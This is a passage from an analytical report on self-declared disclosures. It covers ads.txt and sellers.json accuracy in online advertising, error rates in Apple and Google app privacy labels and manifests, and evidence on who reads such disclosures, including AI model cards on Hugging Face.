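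An account number that appears in two sites' ads.txt files does not prove that money changed hands, since any site can copy a number. Vekaria and colleagues therefore looked for the account numbers in live advertising traffic on the 669 misinformation sites. They found 297 shared accounts in use at 38 exchanges. At least 203 of these accounts served sites with different owners, and only 15 clearly served sites with a single owner.

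They also recorded 4,246 advertisements on the misinformation sites, from 2,068 brands. Fifty-five of these brands, including Nike, Intel and Harvard, had websites among the thousand most popular. More than half of the sites that used dark pools carried ads from these well-known brands, compared with less than a third of the sites that did not. The pools may not explain the whole gap, because more popular sites may attract both better advertisers and more offers to share accounts. When the researchers wrote to the 55 brands, eight of the 11 that replied said they had not known about the ads and did not want them there. Four had been using a service that was supposed to keep their ads off such sites.

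### Who can correct the records

Telling companies about false records should help if the records mostly come from ignorance. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) tried this over nine months in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*. They identified 26,100 dark pools and wrote first to publishers whose account numbers appeared in dubious sites' files, then to the ad networks involved, and finally to advertisers. A random third of each group received no message until the end. The researchers then paired each recipient with a similar company that had not been notified.

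Of the ad networks notified, 81.6% reduced their dark pools relative to the company they were paired with. The average improvement was less than one pool per network, however, so most of the problem remained. Only 54% of publishers improved relative to their counterparts, which is close to what chance would produce, and the average for publishers got slightly worse. Publishers can edit their own files, but they cannot remove their account numbers from anyone else's. The networks issue the accounts and can withdraw them.

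The replies suggest both carelessness and evasion. One ad network insisted that all the sites in its report were legitimate, and within hours added a note to its sellers.json file that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher. A publisher with a faulty ads.txt file explained, "I've always just included whatever lines that [AdX] tell us to add."

That habit may help explain why the files have become so long. In April 2019 the median file in Bashir and colleagues' crawl had 40 valid lines, up from 25 a year earlier. In November 2026 Bădică and Bădică reported on 5,315 sites that offered their space to several exchanges at once, whose files contained 5,002,795 lines, an average of about 940 per site. The two samples are too different to show a trend, but a publisher with 940 lines has probably not looked into every account. Adding a line costs the publisher nothing and may bring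 in another bidder.

If a publisher recklessly pastes a line supplied by a reseller it knows nothing about into its ads.txt file, that reseller still has genuine permission to sell the publisher's ad space. A buyer's check will confirm the permission but cannot show whether the publisher gave it any thought.

### Permissions worked better than descriptions

The ads.txt standard gave buyers lists of permitted sellers, and most of the sales that researchers could observe complied with them. But ads.txt and sellers.json failed to give buyers reliable information about who those sellers were. The most likely reason is that the permissions authorise sales, while the other entries only describe the sellers. Strict buyers stop buying through an exchange if a publisher leaves it out of the file, but a sale still goes ahead if the publisher wrongly lists the seller as DIRECT.

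Shared accounts fit this explanation well. The owner of fakesportsnews.example has authorised the exchange to sell the site's ad space, and the account holder has agreed, so every permission in the chain is genuine. The buyer is wrong about who owns the site, which is a matter of description rather than permission.

The authorising parts of the files contain errors too. In the comparison of 251 pairs, the most common fault was an account number that the exchange did not list. Such a line does no harm if the account no longer exists, because nobody can sell through it. The evidence for the two kinds of statement is also uneven, because Bashir and colleagues checked sales by company, while the later studies checked files account by account and so had more chances to find faults. No study has compared the two directly.

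Simplicity is another possible explanation. A line in ads.txt has at most four parts, so it is much easier to write than a P3P policy, and this must have helped publishers adopt the standard. But simple declarations can still be wrong: the choice between DIRECT and RESELLER is often incorrect, and so are sellers.json files, which are hardly more complicated than ads.txt.

A stronger rival explanation is that people were honest when honesty made them money. Publishers lose money to impostors, so they want an accurate list of sellers. Exchanges earn a share of every sale, so they have less reason to turn dubious sites away, and intermediaries can charge more if they pass for publishers. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found 33 ad networks that other networks had registered as publishers. One of them, Kiosked, appeared as a publisher in 67 other networks' lists.

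Errors that benefit nobody would help to separate the two explanations. A publisher that marks its own account RESELLER makes its ad space look less attractive, yet among ordinary sites this mismatch was almost as common as the profitable one, at 47% against 51%. This suggests that descriptions are sometimes wrong even without a motive, but the evidence is weak because an intermediary posing as a publisher in the exchange's list would produce the same mismatch.

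In practice the two explanations overlap. A publisher has a reason to get its permissions right because a wrong one tends to cost it money, whereas a wrong description costs the advertiser, who usually cannot see the error.

A dominant buyer can make companies publish a record, but it can keep the record accurate only where it has something to check it against. Far fewer publishers would have posted an ads.txt file if large buyers such as Google had not refused unauthorised ad space. Internet Explorer was also powerful enough to make thousands of companies publish P3P policies, but many of those policies were meaningless. Google's software could enforce ads.txt because the bid request and the publisher's file contained everything it needed. Google had no comparable way to find out who owned fakesportsnews.example.

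Papadogiannakis and colleagues propose that exchanges list every website that may use each direct account and limit how many sites an account can have. Buyers could then refuse any site that isn't listed. nbanews.example would be on the list, but fakesportsnews.example would not be unless the exchange had approved it. The exchange, rather than the buyers, would have to work out who owns each site, although it earns money from every site it approves.

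## Privacy labels: how often they are wrong, and why

Apple and Google decide which apps may appear in their stores, so they can require developers to publish a privacy label. Like P3P policies, the labels are developers' own descriptions of their data practices, and neither company vouches for them.

Researchers have checked privacy labels against the data that apps send, the apps' code and the developers' privacy policies. They report faults in 8% to more than 90% of apps, and the figures vary largely because the researchers count different things. Most faults are omissions, often of data sent to another company whose code the developer has built into the app.

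### What developers have to declare

Apple has required privacy labels on new and updated apps since December 2020. A developer whose app collects no data chooses "Data Not Collected". Other developers pick the data their apps collect from a list of 32 items, such as "Email Address" and "Precise Location", and sort it into three groups: data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. For linked and unlinked data, they also choose from six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising.

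*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules behind the form. Data counts as collected if it leaves the device in a way that lets the developer or its partners use it for an extended period. The developer must declare everything the app collects, including data that a partner's code sends straight to the partner, and must keep the label up to date.

Google introduced its version, the Data Safety section, in 2022 and required it from 20 July that year. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, count 38 data types in 14 categories. Developers declare separately what they collect and what they share with third parties, choose from seven purposes, and answer security questions, such as whether they encrypt data before sending it.

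The two companies' definitions differ. According to Mozilla (2023), which makes the Firefox browser, Google lets developers leave out data that they share with "service providers". A developer can therefore answer honestly in both stores and still have labels that do not match. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, which found that 60% of them listed different practices on their two labels. Some of those differences are probably errors, but the figure cannot show how many.

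### How many apps have a label

*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) recorded the labels of about 1.6 million apps in 50 snapshots between July 2021 and October 2022. The share of apps with a label rose from 42.1% to 70.1%, mostly because new apps had to have one. Older apps didn't need a label until their next update.

Of the labelled apps, 41.8% had "Data Not Collected". Developers who needed a label to release an update chose this answer 50% of the time, compared with 41% of the time for those who added a label voluntarily. Balash and colleagues suspect that some developers picked the quickest answer that would get their update into the store. The gap fits that suspicion, but the researchers did not test the apps, and developers who volunteer may differ in other ways.

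Coverage was lower in Google's store. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023) found that only 46.8% of 1.1 million apps with at least 1,000 downloads had a label in May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline. The share rose steadily with popularity, from 39% of the least downloaded apps to all of those with over ten billion downloads. *KeyDroid* (2025) reports that coverage had grown considerably about a year later but was still well short of Google's requirement.

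### Checking labels against what apps send

The most direct way to test a label is to run the app, record the data it sends and look for anything the developer did not declare. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) did this for Apple's Vision Pro headset in *AVP-Inspect*. Apple provides no way for software to operate the headset automatically, so they built a small device that acted as a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. It clicked through 324 apps for up to 20 minutes each, and 247 of them sent data.

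The researchers saw 188 apps send data that the developer had not properly disclosed in at least one of three places, which were the privacy policy, the label, and the privacy manifest (a file that developers write mainly for Apple's software). These apps made up 58% of all those tested and 76% of those that sent any data. Labels accounted for 1,785 of the 3,452 violations, more than either policies or manifests, but some of the 188 apps may have had a correct label and a faulty policy.

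Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, found a very different rate in Google's Spanish store, where only 7.7% of the 2,441 apps with labels sent data that the labels didn't declare. They ran each app for five minutes, with automated taps for the last three. When they compared the apps' traffic with privacy policies instead of labels, the rate was 22.5%.

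Moran and colleagues advise caution about the low figure because they checked fewer kinds of data in labels than in policies. Policies most often omitted technical information about the phone, such as its model and build number, which appeared in almost all the traffic containing personal data. Xiong and colleagues treated similar details as diagnostic data that developers should declare on the label. Much of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from how each team classified a device's model name.

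The choice of apps also matters, as Xiao and colleagues' larger study of iPhone apps shows. They ran 5,102 apps for three minutes each on modified iPhones. Their software recorded what each app sent and which part of the code had asked for the data, then used a trained classifier to infer the purpose. They looked for three kinds of fault, illustrated here with an invented weather app:

| Data | Purpose on the label | Purpose inferred from traffic | Fault |
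|---|---|---|---|
| User ID | Not on the label | Analytics | Neglect |
| Device ID | Analytics | Third-party advertising | Contrary |
| Coarse location | App functionality | App functionality and third-party advertising | Inadequate |

They found at least one fault in the privacy labels of 3,423 apps, or 67%. Developers had left out data in 3,281 apps, given the wrong purpose in 1,628 and listed only some of the purposes in 677. These groups overlap because many apps had several faults. In 347 apps, the developer had said the app needed the data to function, but the classifier indicated that the data was used for advertising.

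The 67% comes from apps that Xiao and colleagues chose because they were likely to have problems, so it does not describe Apple's store as a whole. Of the 366,685 apps they downloaded, they sampled from the 194,320 that either used functions giving access to sensitive data or had labels that conflicted with their policies. When they tested 400 of the remaining apps, only 9.75% had faulty labels. Weighting the two groups by size gives roughly 40% for all the downloaded apps.

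Even that estimate is rough. The researchers found the apps by searching the store for the names of Android apps, so the collection was not a random sample. The software also missed some faulty labels. In a trial on apps that experts had checked by hand, it flagged 76.5% of the apps with faulty labels, and about 94% of the apps it flagged did have them.

In the first public test, which was much smaller, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post checked a couple of dozen iPhone apps in January 2021 and found misleading or inaccurate labels on more than a dozen. *Misleading and Inaccurate iOS Privacy Labels* (2021) quotes Fowler's example of Satisfying Slime Simulator, a de-stressing app that had Apple's best privacy rating but sent Facebook and Google a way to track the phone. Fowler also pointed out Apple's small print: "This information has not been verified by Apple."

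The label on the PBS Kids Video app, one of Fowler's examples, was wrong only briefly. John Gruber explained that PBS had written it for a new version of the app that was not yet in the store. He doubted that PBS would have removed the tracking identifier from the app without Apple's labels.

Traffic tests are good at finding omissions but cannot show what happens to data after it reaches a server. On Apple's form, developers state whether they link data to the user's identity. Xiao and colleagues left that question out because companies often do the linking on their own servers. A traffic test of Norwell's assistant would likewise show prompts leaving the customer's computer, but not whether Norwell deleted them or kept them for ninety days.

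Testing also detects only the data transfers it triggers. Automated tapping rarely gets past a login page, so an app that appears to send nothing may send a lot of data once someone logs in. For the same reason, testing cannot easily prove that a developer has declared more data than the app collects.

### Checking labels against privacy policies

Comparing a label with the developer's privacy policy takes much less work than running the app, and it produces the highest error rates. Khatun and Bello had a language model read the policies of 6,051 Android apps and list the categories of data that each developer said it collected or shared. They compared each list with the app's label, category by category, and found that the two disagreed on 33% of the answers about collection and 31% of those about sharing.

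Some of the agreement was due to chance, since most developers leave most categories blank in both documents. Khatun and Bello corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The scores were about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. Disagreements usually involved data that the developer mentioned in the policy but left off the label, and more than 90% of apps had at least one such omission.

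The 90% figure counts every app with at least one disagreement among 14 categories, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If a language model misread one category in twenty at random, about half of all consistent apps would appear to have a mismatch (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). In a test on 100 policies, about 9% of the categories that Khatun and Bello's model listed as collected were wrong, and it missed 7% of those it should have listed.

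Other comparisons give lower but still large figures. Silva and colleagues found discrepancies in 53% of 7,770 popular mobile games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. Moran and colleagues found them in 70.8% of the 2,047 Spanish apps that had both documents, even though only 7.7% of labels had failed their traffic test. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reports that some of the 49 apps studied had "no data" labels even though their policies described collecting or sharing data.

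Mozilla manually compared the privacy labels and policies of the 20 most popular free apps and the 20 most popular paid apps in Google's store. It graded 16 labels "Poor", 15 "Needs Improvement" and six "OK"; three developers had not filled in the form. TikTok and Twitter both declared that they shared no data with third parties, but their policies described sharing it with advertisers. A Google spokesperson told The Record that Mozilla had confused policies covering entire companies with labels covering individual apps.

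This objection is partly right. A policy often covers a website and several apps and services, so it can correctly list data that one of the apps does not collect. The 7,770 games that Silva and colleagues studied shared 3,400 policies. When the researchers combined the labels of all the games under each policy, the match between labels and policies improved, but only by about nine percentage points for collection. They also searched the games' code and found no sign of many kinds of data listed in the policies. They suspect that developers write broad policies to protect themselves from later complaints. If so, the label may be more accurate than the policy.

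A privacy label can match the app's privacy policy and still be wrong. Xiao and colleagues saw undeclared data in 3,281 iPhone apps, and 2,346 of those had labels that were consistent with their policies. The developers had apparently left the same data out of both, so comparing the two documents would have missed the omissions in more than two-thirds of these apps.

### Why there is no single error rate

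Khandelwal and colleagues looked for errors without running the apps or reading their policies. They searched the code of 15,000 popular Android apps whose developers declared that they shared no data, looking for ready-made components from other companies. They found advertising or analytics components in 42% of the apps and concluded that developers were clearly under-reporting. Many probably were, but a component may be inactive, and an analytics company may count as a "service provider" under Google's exemption.

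The same team found labels that were hard to reconcile with the apps. For example, 11.5% of apps declared that they collected or shared the user's precise location but never asked the phone for permission to use it. More than 3,500 apps listed at least six of the seven possible purposes for every type of data, perhaps because developers thought it safest to tick everything.

*Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) classed 11% of 70 manually read Google labels as over-reporting and 13% as under-reporting. But the under-reporting group consisted of labels that declared no data collection or only one type of data, such as the label for Signal, a messaging app. A developer who collects almost nothing and honestly declares it would fall into the same group.

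Each method can find some errors and is bound to miss others:

| Method | What it can find | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic | Data missing from the label | Later use of the data; anything the test did not trigger |
| Searching the code | Components that could send undeclared data | Whether the app uses them, and for what |
| Comparing label and policy | Contradictions between the two | Which one is wrong; omissions they share |
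| Comparing answers with permissions | Careless or implausible answers | Plausible answers that are false |

Method alone does not explain the differences between the results. Arkalakis and colleagues, cited by Silva and colleagues, recorded the behaviour of nearly 5,000 Android apps and found misleading labels on 81%. That is more than ten times the rate Moran and colleagues found for the same store. The two teams tested different apps at different times and may not have counted the same things as errors.

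None of these samples represents a whole app store. They include headset apps, popular games, Spanish public services, and iPhone apps that the researchers already suspected. An average of their results would not describe any real group of apps. Most of the headline figures count any error, so an average would also treat a label that omits screen size the same as one that hides the sale of someone's location.

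Researchers have found many wrong labels in both stores with every method they have tried. A "Data Not Collected" label is therefore some evidence that an app's developer collects little data, but not enough to rely on.

### Borrowed code

Most developers build their apps partly from software development kits (SDKs), packages of code from other companies that handle jobs such as showing advertisements, taking payments or reporting crashes. An SDK often sends data directly to the company that made it, and the app's developer may never see that data.

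The omissions mostly involve data sent to third parties. In the games Xiao and colleagues tested, 97% of the undeclared data went to third parties, and in education apps 81% did. Among the Vision Pro apps, only 9% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that went to the app's own developer. Developers seem to know reasonably well what their own code collects.

Developers could ask the SDK companies what to declare, but the answers are unreliable. Xiao and colleagues looked at 30 popular SDKs and found that 18 came with advice on filling in Apple's label. They built sample apps to see what each SDK collected. The advice was incorrect for seven SDKs, incomplete for three and vague for one. Flurry's analytics SDK, for example, collected precise location by default, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location. The researchers linked this SDK to 76 apps with faulty labels.

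Android developers also describe the problem themselves in *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023), which draws on 889 of their replies. Google holds developers responsible for the libraries they use, including its own, so one developer "had to guess that Google is sending data". Another had removed Google's analytics and advertising code and then updated the label, which shows that developers can keep a label correct when they know what a component does.

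### Definitions, stale labels and motives

A developer may know exactly what data an app sends but not how to label it. Apple's identifier for vendors, for example, is the same for all of one company's apps on a phone. Xiao and colleagues counted it as a "Device ID", but the developers of 376 apps they tested, and some SDK companies, may not have. Another 140 apps collected precise location although their developers had declared it as coarse.

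Ten developers replied to Xiong and colleagues' reports, and five of them thought their labels already covered the data. One argued that "Usage Data" included a device identifier sent to an analytics company, though Apple's rules require a separate entry for it. Another objected that a token showing which advertisement had led to a download was not a persistent device identifier. These disputes resemble the P3P working group's arguments over "identified data", but thousands of developers each have to settle them alone.

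Purposes are even harder to label correctly. Xiao and colleagues' classifier sometimes confused data used to make an app work with data used to personalise it, because both are usually sent to the developer's servers. A careful developer could easily make the same mistake, so some of the purposes marked "contrary" may reflect a poor schema more than a false statement.

Labels can also be accurate when written and then go out of date. Of the million or so labelled apps that Balash and colleagues followed, developers changed the labels of only 18,698, usually to add data collection. Developers update apps and SDKs often, so a lack of changes to report is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Google's labels changed more, with about 40% of apps having at least one revision in the first year, while developers were still learning the form. The replies that Khandelwal and colleagues received suggest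 that many developers cared more about getting the form accepted than about getting it right.

Some developers have a reason to mislead. Balash and colleagues cite research in which demand for apps fell after their labels disclosed sensitive data, so omitting that data can be profitable. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that opened a page in the phone's web browser and passed personal data in the page's address. Apple's rules exempt data collected while people browse the open web, so the developers could plausibly leave this data off their labels. In one Brazilian bank's app, the data included the user's precise coordinates, and the page sent them to nine other domains, including LinkedIn's and Google's.

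But deception cannot be the main explanation for every kind of error. A developer gains nothing by claiming to collect locations that the app has no permission to see. Moran and colleagues also found undeclared data in 7.1% of labelled apps from Spanish public bodies and 7.9% of commercial ones, although public bodies have much less to gain from a flattering label. The two groups of apps differ in many other respects, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with developers often making honest mistakes that the commercial incentive does little to correct.

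### Privacy manifests

Apple's main technical remedy is the privacy manifest, which the developer packages inside the app. According to Xiong and colleagues, Apple has required it since May 2024 so that software can check an app's data practices during review. In simplified form, an invented app's manifest might look like this:

```
NSPrivacyTracking:            false
NSPrivacyTrackingDomains:     none
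NSPrivacyCollectedDataTypes:  none
NSPrivacyAccessedAPITypes:    free disk space
                              (reason: check room for downloads)
```

The first three fields cover tracking, the internet domains involved in it, and the data collected. The last gives the developer's reasons for using certain operating system functions that could reveal private information.

Only 84 of the 324 Vision Pro apps had a manifest, although some of the others may date from before the requirement. All 84 included reasons for using system functions, but only 30 listed any data collected. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most developers treat the manifest as a formality for using those functions.

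The researchers found faults in 41 of the 84 manifests. In 23 of these, the developer had set tracking to "false" but the app sent data to domains that the researchers classed as trackers, such as mixpanel.com and doubleclick.net. A few of these cases may be debatable, because whether a developer's use of Mixpanel, an analytics service, counts as tracking under Apple's definition depends partly on what happens to the data later. In most of the other 18 faulty manifests, the developer had listed some kinds of data and left out others.

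These figures show that moving a declaration into a more precise format was not enough to make it accurate. Nobody measured the same apps before and after manifests, so the figures don't show whether manifests have made labels better or worse.

A manifest would be more useful if SDK companies supplied the entries for their own code. The app's developer would not have to guess, and Apple could compare the developer's declaration with the SDK company's, as ad buyers do with ads.txt and sellers.json. Moran and colleagues see manifests and Google's SDK Index, a catalogue of SDKs for Android, as steps towards linking declarations to the components that create the data flows, but add that someone still needs to test the results. The faulty guides for 11 of 18 SDKs support this point, since a developer who copied one exactly would have matched the SDK company's record and still been wrong.

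### Store review and label-making tools

The stores have considerable power over developers but have used it mostly to make them fill in the form. Google says that developers "are responsible for making complete and accurate declarations". It can block updates or remove an app when it finds a discrepancy, and it offers a service, Checks, that compares an app's permissions and traffic with its label before the developer submits the app. In February 2021 two senior members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Apple's chief executive, urging the company to improve the validity of its labels. Five years later, Apple reproduced and confirmed the faults that Xiong and colleagues reported in Vision Pro apps, which suggests that its review had not stopped them.

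Telling developers about errors has had little visible effect so far. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for 119 of the 188 developers and wrote to them. Ten replied, and two agreed to revise or clarify their disclosures. One of the two, the maker of a sunset-forecasting app, added a user identifier to its label.

Stores could test far more apps than they appear to. Xiao and colleagues' system could run about 600 apps a day on four iPhones. At that rate, 400 phones could get through all 1.6 million apps in Apple's store in less than a month. About a fifth of the apps they tried would not run properly, mostly because the apps resisted modified phones or monitoring, but Apple controls the operating system and could probably avoid many of these failures. Roughly one flagged app in sixteen would be a false alarm, so developers would need a way to appeal. Rejecting apps on this evidence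 would give developers a reason to find out what their SDKs send, which an unchecked form does not.

Tools that generate labels address errors earlier, when the label is being written. Xiao and colleagues describe a tool by Gardner and colleagues that searches an iPhone app's code for likely data collection, then asks the developer about what it finds. *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025) argues that automatic generators could keep labels current as the code changes, much as Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to build system cards from a developer's own records. Neither store requires such a tool, and none of the large surveys compared labels made with these tools to labels written by hand, so the tools' effect on accuracy across a store is unknown.

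The tools should help most with forgotten SDKs and outdated entries, which leave traces in the code. They can do much less about purposes. A generator can detect that an app sends a location to the developer's server, but the developer has to specify whether the company uses that location to show a map, sell advertising or both.

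## Who reads disclosures and what they do with them

A disclosure can have three kinds of reader: members of the public choosing something for themselves, specialists acting for other people (such as journalists, researchers, regulators and purchasing staff), and software. The evidence of use is strongest for specialists and a few dominant programs. Members of the public will act on a rating that appears where they are already looking, but few seek one out. There is little evidence that anyone except specialists uses AI system cards.

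### Shoppers who paid extra for privacy

Privacy Finder, a search engine that Cranor's group built, let people use P3P without having heard of it. It read websites' P3P policies, compared them with a set of privacy preferences, and showed a rating of up to four green boxes beside each search result.

In an experiment first published as *Timing is everything?* (2009), 89 people came to a laboratory to try a new shopping search engine. Each bought two items with their own credit card, one of which the researchers expected to raise privacy concerns. The researchers had arranged prices with the shops so that the shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Cranor reports that most participants who saw no ratings bought from the cheapest shops. Among those who saw ratings, a significant number paid extra for better privacy, especially on the sensitive item. The ratings had the most influence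 when they appeared in the search results, before people visited any shop.

An earlier experiment estimated how much extra people would pay. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, had participants buy batteries and a sex toy, each costing about $15. Participants received $45 and kept whatever they did not spend. Those who saw privacy ratings paid on average 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the toy than those who saw none. Another group saw the same green boxes that displayed the privacy ratings, but was told they showed accessibility for people with impaired sight. This group paid about the same as people who saw no boxes, so shoppers were responding to what the ratings meant.

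The researchers screened out one applicant in eight for having too little concern about privacy. They also chose shops that participants would not know, which probably gave the ratings more influence than they would have had beside a familiar name. Because the cheapest shop was always the first result, some participants who saw no ratings may have just clicked on the top link.

The effect carried over to everyday searching. Tsai, Egelman and Cranor collected more than 15,000 searches from 460 people over ten months, and found that people were more likely to visit sites with high ratings, even those near the bottom of the page. Sites with low ratings did no worse than sites with none. An honest but unflattering policy therefore seems to have done a site little harm in Privacy Finder, whereas in Internet Explorer it could get the site's cookies blocked.

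In *IoTMarketplace*, an experiment on buying internet-connected devices, people who saw only privacy indicators did not consistently choose the more private products. Buyers did so, even at a higher price, when the shop's interface also tried to counter their psychological biases.

None of these experiments tested whether the shops followed their privacy policies. Privacy Finder relied on the sites' P3P policies without checking them, so a shopper could have paid 60 cents extra to buy from a site whose policy was false.

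### What iPhone users made of Apple's labels

Apple's labels reached far more people than Privacy Finder, but few of them seem to have noticed the labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, interviewed 24 iPhone users in early 2022, more than a year after the labels appeared. Before mentioning labels, the interviewer asked how they chose apps. Participants cared about what an app did, its reviews and its price, and rarely thought about privacy before downloading. Most had never noticed the labels, and many did not scroll far enough down an app's page to reach them.

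Participants then read the labels for two food-ordering apps, DoorDash and Chipotle. All of them found at least one term confusing or misunderstood it. For example, some thought "Data Used to Track You" meant following their location, when Apple means linking their data with other companies' data for advertising or sharing their data with data brokers. Most wrongly believed Apple had checked the labels.

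One participant noticed a possible error in Chipotle's label, which listed names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers under "Data Not Linked to You". She objected that such details obviously identify a person, and she could not tell whether the company was lying or drawing some fine distinction. Zhang and colleagues point out that entries like this can make people trust labels less.

By the end of the interviews, most participants called the labels useful and said they would look at them in future. A few deleted apps during the interview or planned to. But they had just spent about an hour discussing the labels with a researcher, so their intentions may not have lasted. In a larger online experiment in January 2023, many entries on privacy labels made the 1,505 participants less willing to install an app, but that experiment also measured what people said they would do.

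Privacy Finder and Apple's labels differ most in placement and level of detail. Privacy Finder put a simple score next to the price, while Apple put a long list of data types below the reviews. Cranor's group had also tried showing people every P3P field in one table, which overwhelmed them. The group then reduced 17 categories of data to ten rows and 12 purposes to four columns, and people found information in the new version faster and more accurately than in ordinary privacy policies. The full record was still available to software and experts, so a detailed schema can be shown to people in a simpler form.

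### Did the labels change downloads?

Sales figures don't rely on people's stated intentions. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared the iPhone and Android versions of 7,692 popular apps from January 2020 to August 2021. Google had not yet introduced its own labels, so the Android versions served as a control group. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% on average relative to the Android version, and revenue fell by 15%. Apps that tracked users lost more than twice as much as those that did not. The quarter of apps that declared the least data collection had no statistically significant fall in downloads.

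If labels alone caused the 14% fall in downloads, about one in seven people who would have downloaded an app decided against it because of the label or something they heard about the label. That is hard to reconcile with interviews in which most people had never noticed a label, although 24 people are too few to be conclusive.

The economist Ginger Zhe Jin suggested another explanation when she discussed the paper at a seminar (Jin 2023). In April 2021, during the study period, Apple began showing users a prompt about tracking, which also made it harder for advertisers to tell which advertisements had led to downloads. If developers responded by advertising their iPhone apps less, downloads would have fallen even if nobody had read a label. Jin also asked why developers hardly changed their labels if customers were reacting so strongly.

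The timing gives Bian and colleagues a partial answer. Among the apps that collected the most data, the iPhone's share of downloads dropped just after each app's own label appeared. A store-wide change would not easily explain that. But developers chose when to release the update that added the label, and something else about those updates may have contributed to the drop. Bian and colleagues still reported the 14% figure in a 2024 conference abstract.

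Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, used App Store rankings and found a much smaller effect. They followed the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories and found that labels lowered the rank of top free apps by about 0.5%, or a fifth of one position for an app in 40th place, and had no significant effect on paid apps.

The two results may be compatible, since rankings would barely change if most apps lost downloads together. In that case, labels would have discouraged downloads in general without doing much to steer people towards more private apps. The labels probably had some effect on downloads, but it is unclear how much.

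### Journalists, researchers and investors

Most people don't need to read a disclosure if someone they listen to does. Cranor gives the example of food labels. Studies of the 1990 US nutrition-labelling law found mostly small effects on shoppers, although people on diets found the labels useful. But journalists could also use the figures on the labels. *Men's Health* used them for a series comparing unhealthy foods with better alternatives, and its list of the worst drinks in America made headlines around the world.

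Researchers used structured disclosures to study P3P, ads.txt and privacy labels. Cranor's students covered only 21 sites because translating written policies into P3P's terms by hand was so slow, whereas software could check tens of thousands of compact policies. Khandelwal and colleagues could look for contradictions across Google's store because every developer had filled in the same form. Language models have since reduced the advantage of structured disclosures because they can analyse thousands of written policies, though with some mistakes.

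These researchers mostly wanted to find out whether the disclosures were true, and publishing their findings had some effect. For example, Microsoft withdrew its faulty advice on P3P, and Facebook admitted that it had no P3P policy. But the researchers could not make anyone fix an error, and most of the developers they wrote to about faulty labels never replied.

Investors are another group of specialists who might use disclosures, and they can punish a company by selling its shares. Bian and colleagues found that shares in companies with apps did between 5.7% and 8.2% worse than expected in the six months after the label appeared on the company's most popular app. Jin noted that most of this shortfall came at least 60 days after the labels, and questioned how well investors knew when each label appeared. Share prices reacted immediately to Apple's tracking prompt, so the prompt may explain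 some of the shortfall.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest study of whether anyone uses AI documentation covers model cards rather than system cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined every model on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Popularity may lead to better documentation, so this does not show that cards attract users.

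Most cards left out what a cautious user would want to know:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Two model-building tools had apparently added 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact automatically, so the section would have been rare without them.

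To test whether better cards would increase use, Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card. The team added the cards in two batches a week apart. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards it had not changed.

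In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the first batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in its comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models too. Only the smaller batch therefore gives some support for the idea that detailed cards increase downloads.

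Even a clear rise in downloads would not have shown what people did with the cards. A developer might download a model because its card included working instructions, and skip the section on its limitations. A good card should also persuade some people not to use a model, but the resulting drop in downloads would look like a failure.

More recent cards look more complete, at least on technical matters. Of the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues studied in 2025, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how well people can understand how the model works. Some of the apparent improvement may come from differences in method, because Liang and colleagues searched for keywords in every card while Mamirov and colleagues graded a small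 sample. Neither study checked whether the cards were accurate.

### Who uses AI documentation now

Participants in a workshop that the trade body techUK held in May 2026 found that purchasing staff, who should be among the main users of AI documentation, rarely ask for model cards. According to Wired-GOV's account, this is largely because most do not know how to interpret one. Participants also found suppliers' disclosures inadequate, and thought buyers lacked the knowledge or bargaining power to demand better. These are impressions from one workshop, not survey results, but they suggest that putting the same technical details into a structured file would not help most buyers.

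Buyers want help choosing. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which a third of respondents said their main obstacle was that they lacked the capacity to research and test new AI tools. They complained of too many products with similar marketing. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey of 3,003 US business decision makers, found that their main criteria were accuracy, security and compliance. System cards cover some of these topics, but buyers may get their answers from sales staff, security certificates or their own trials.

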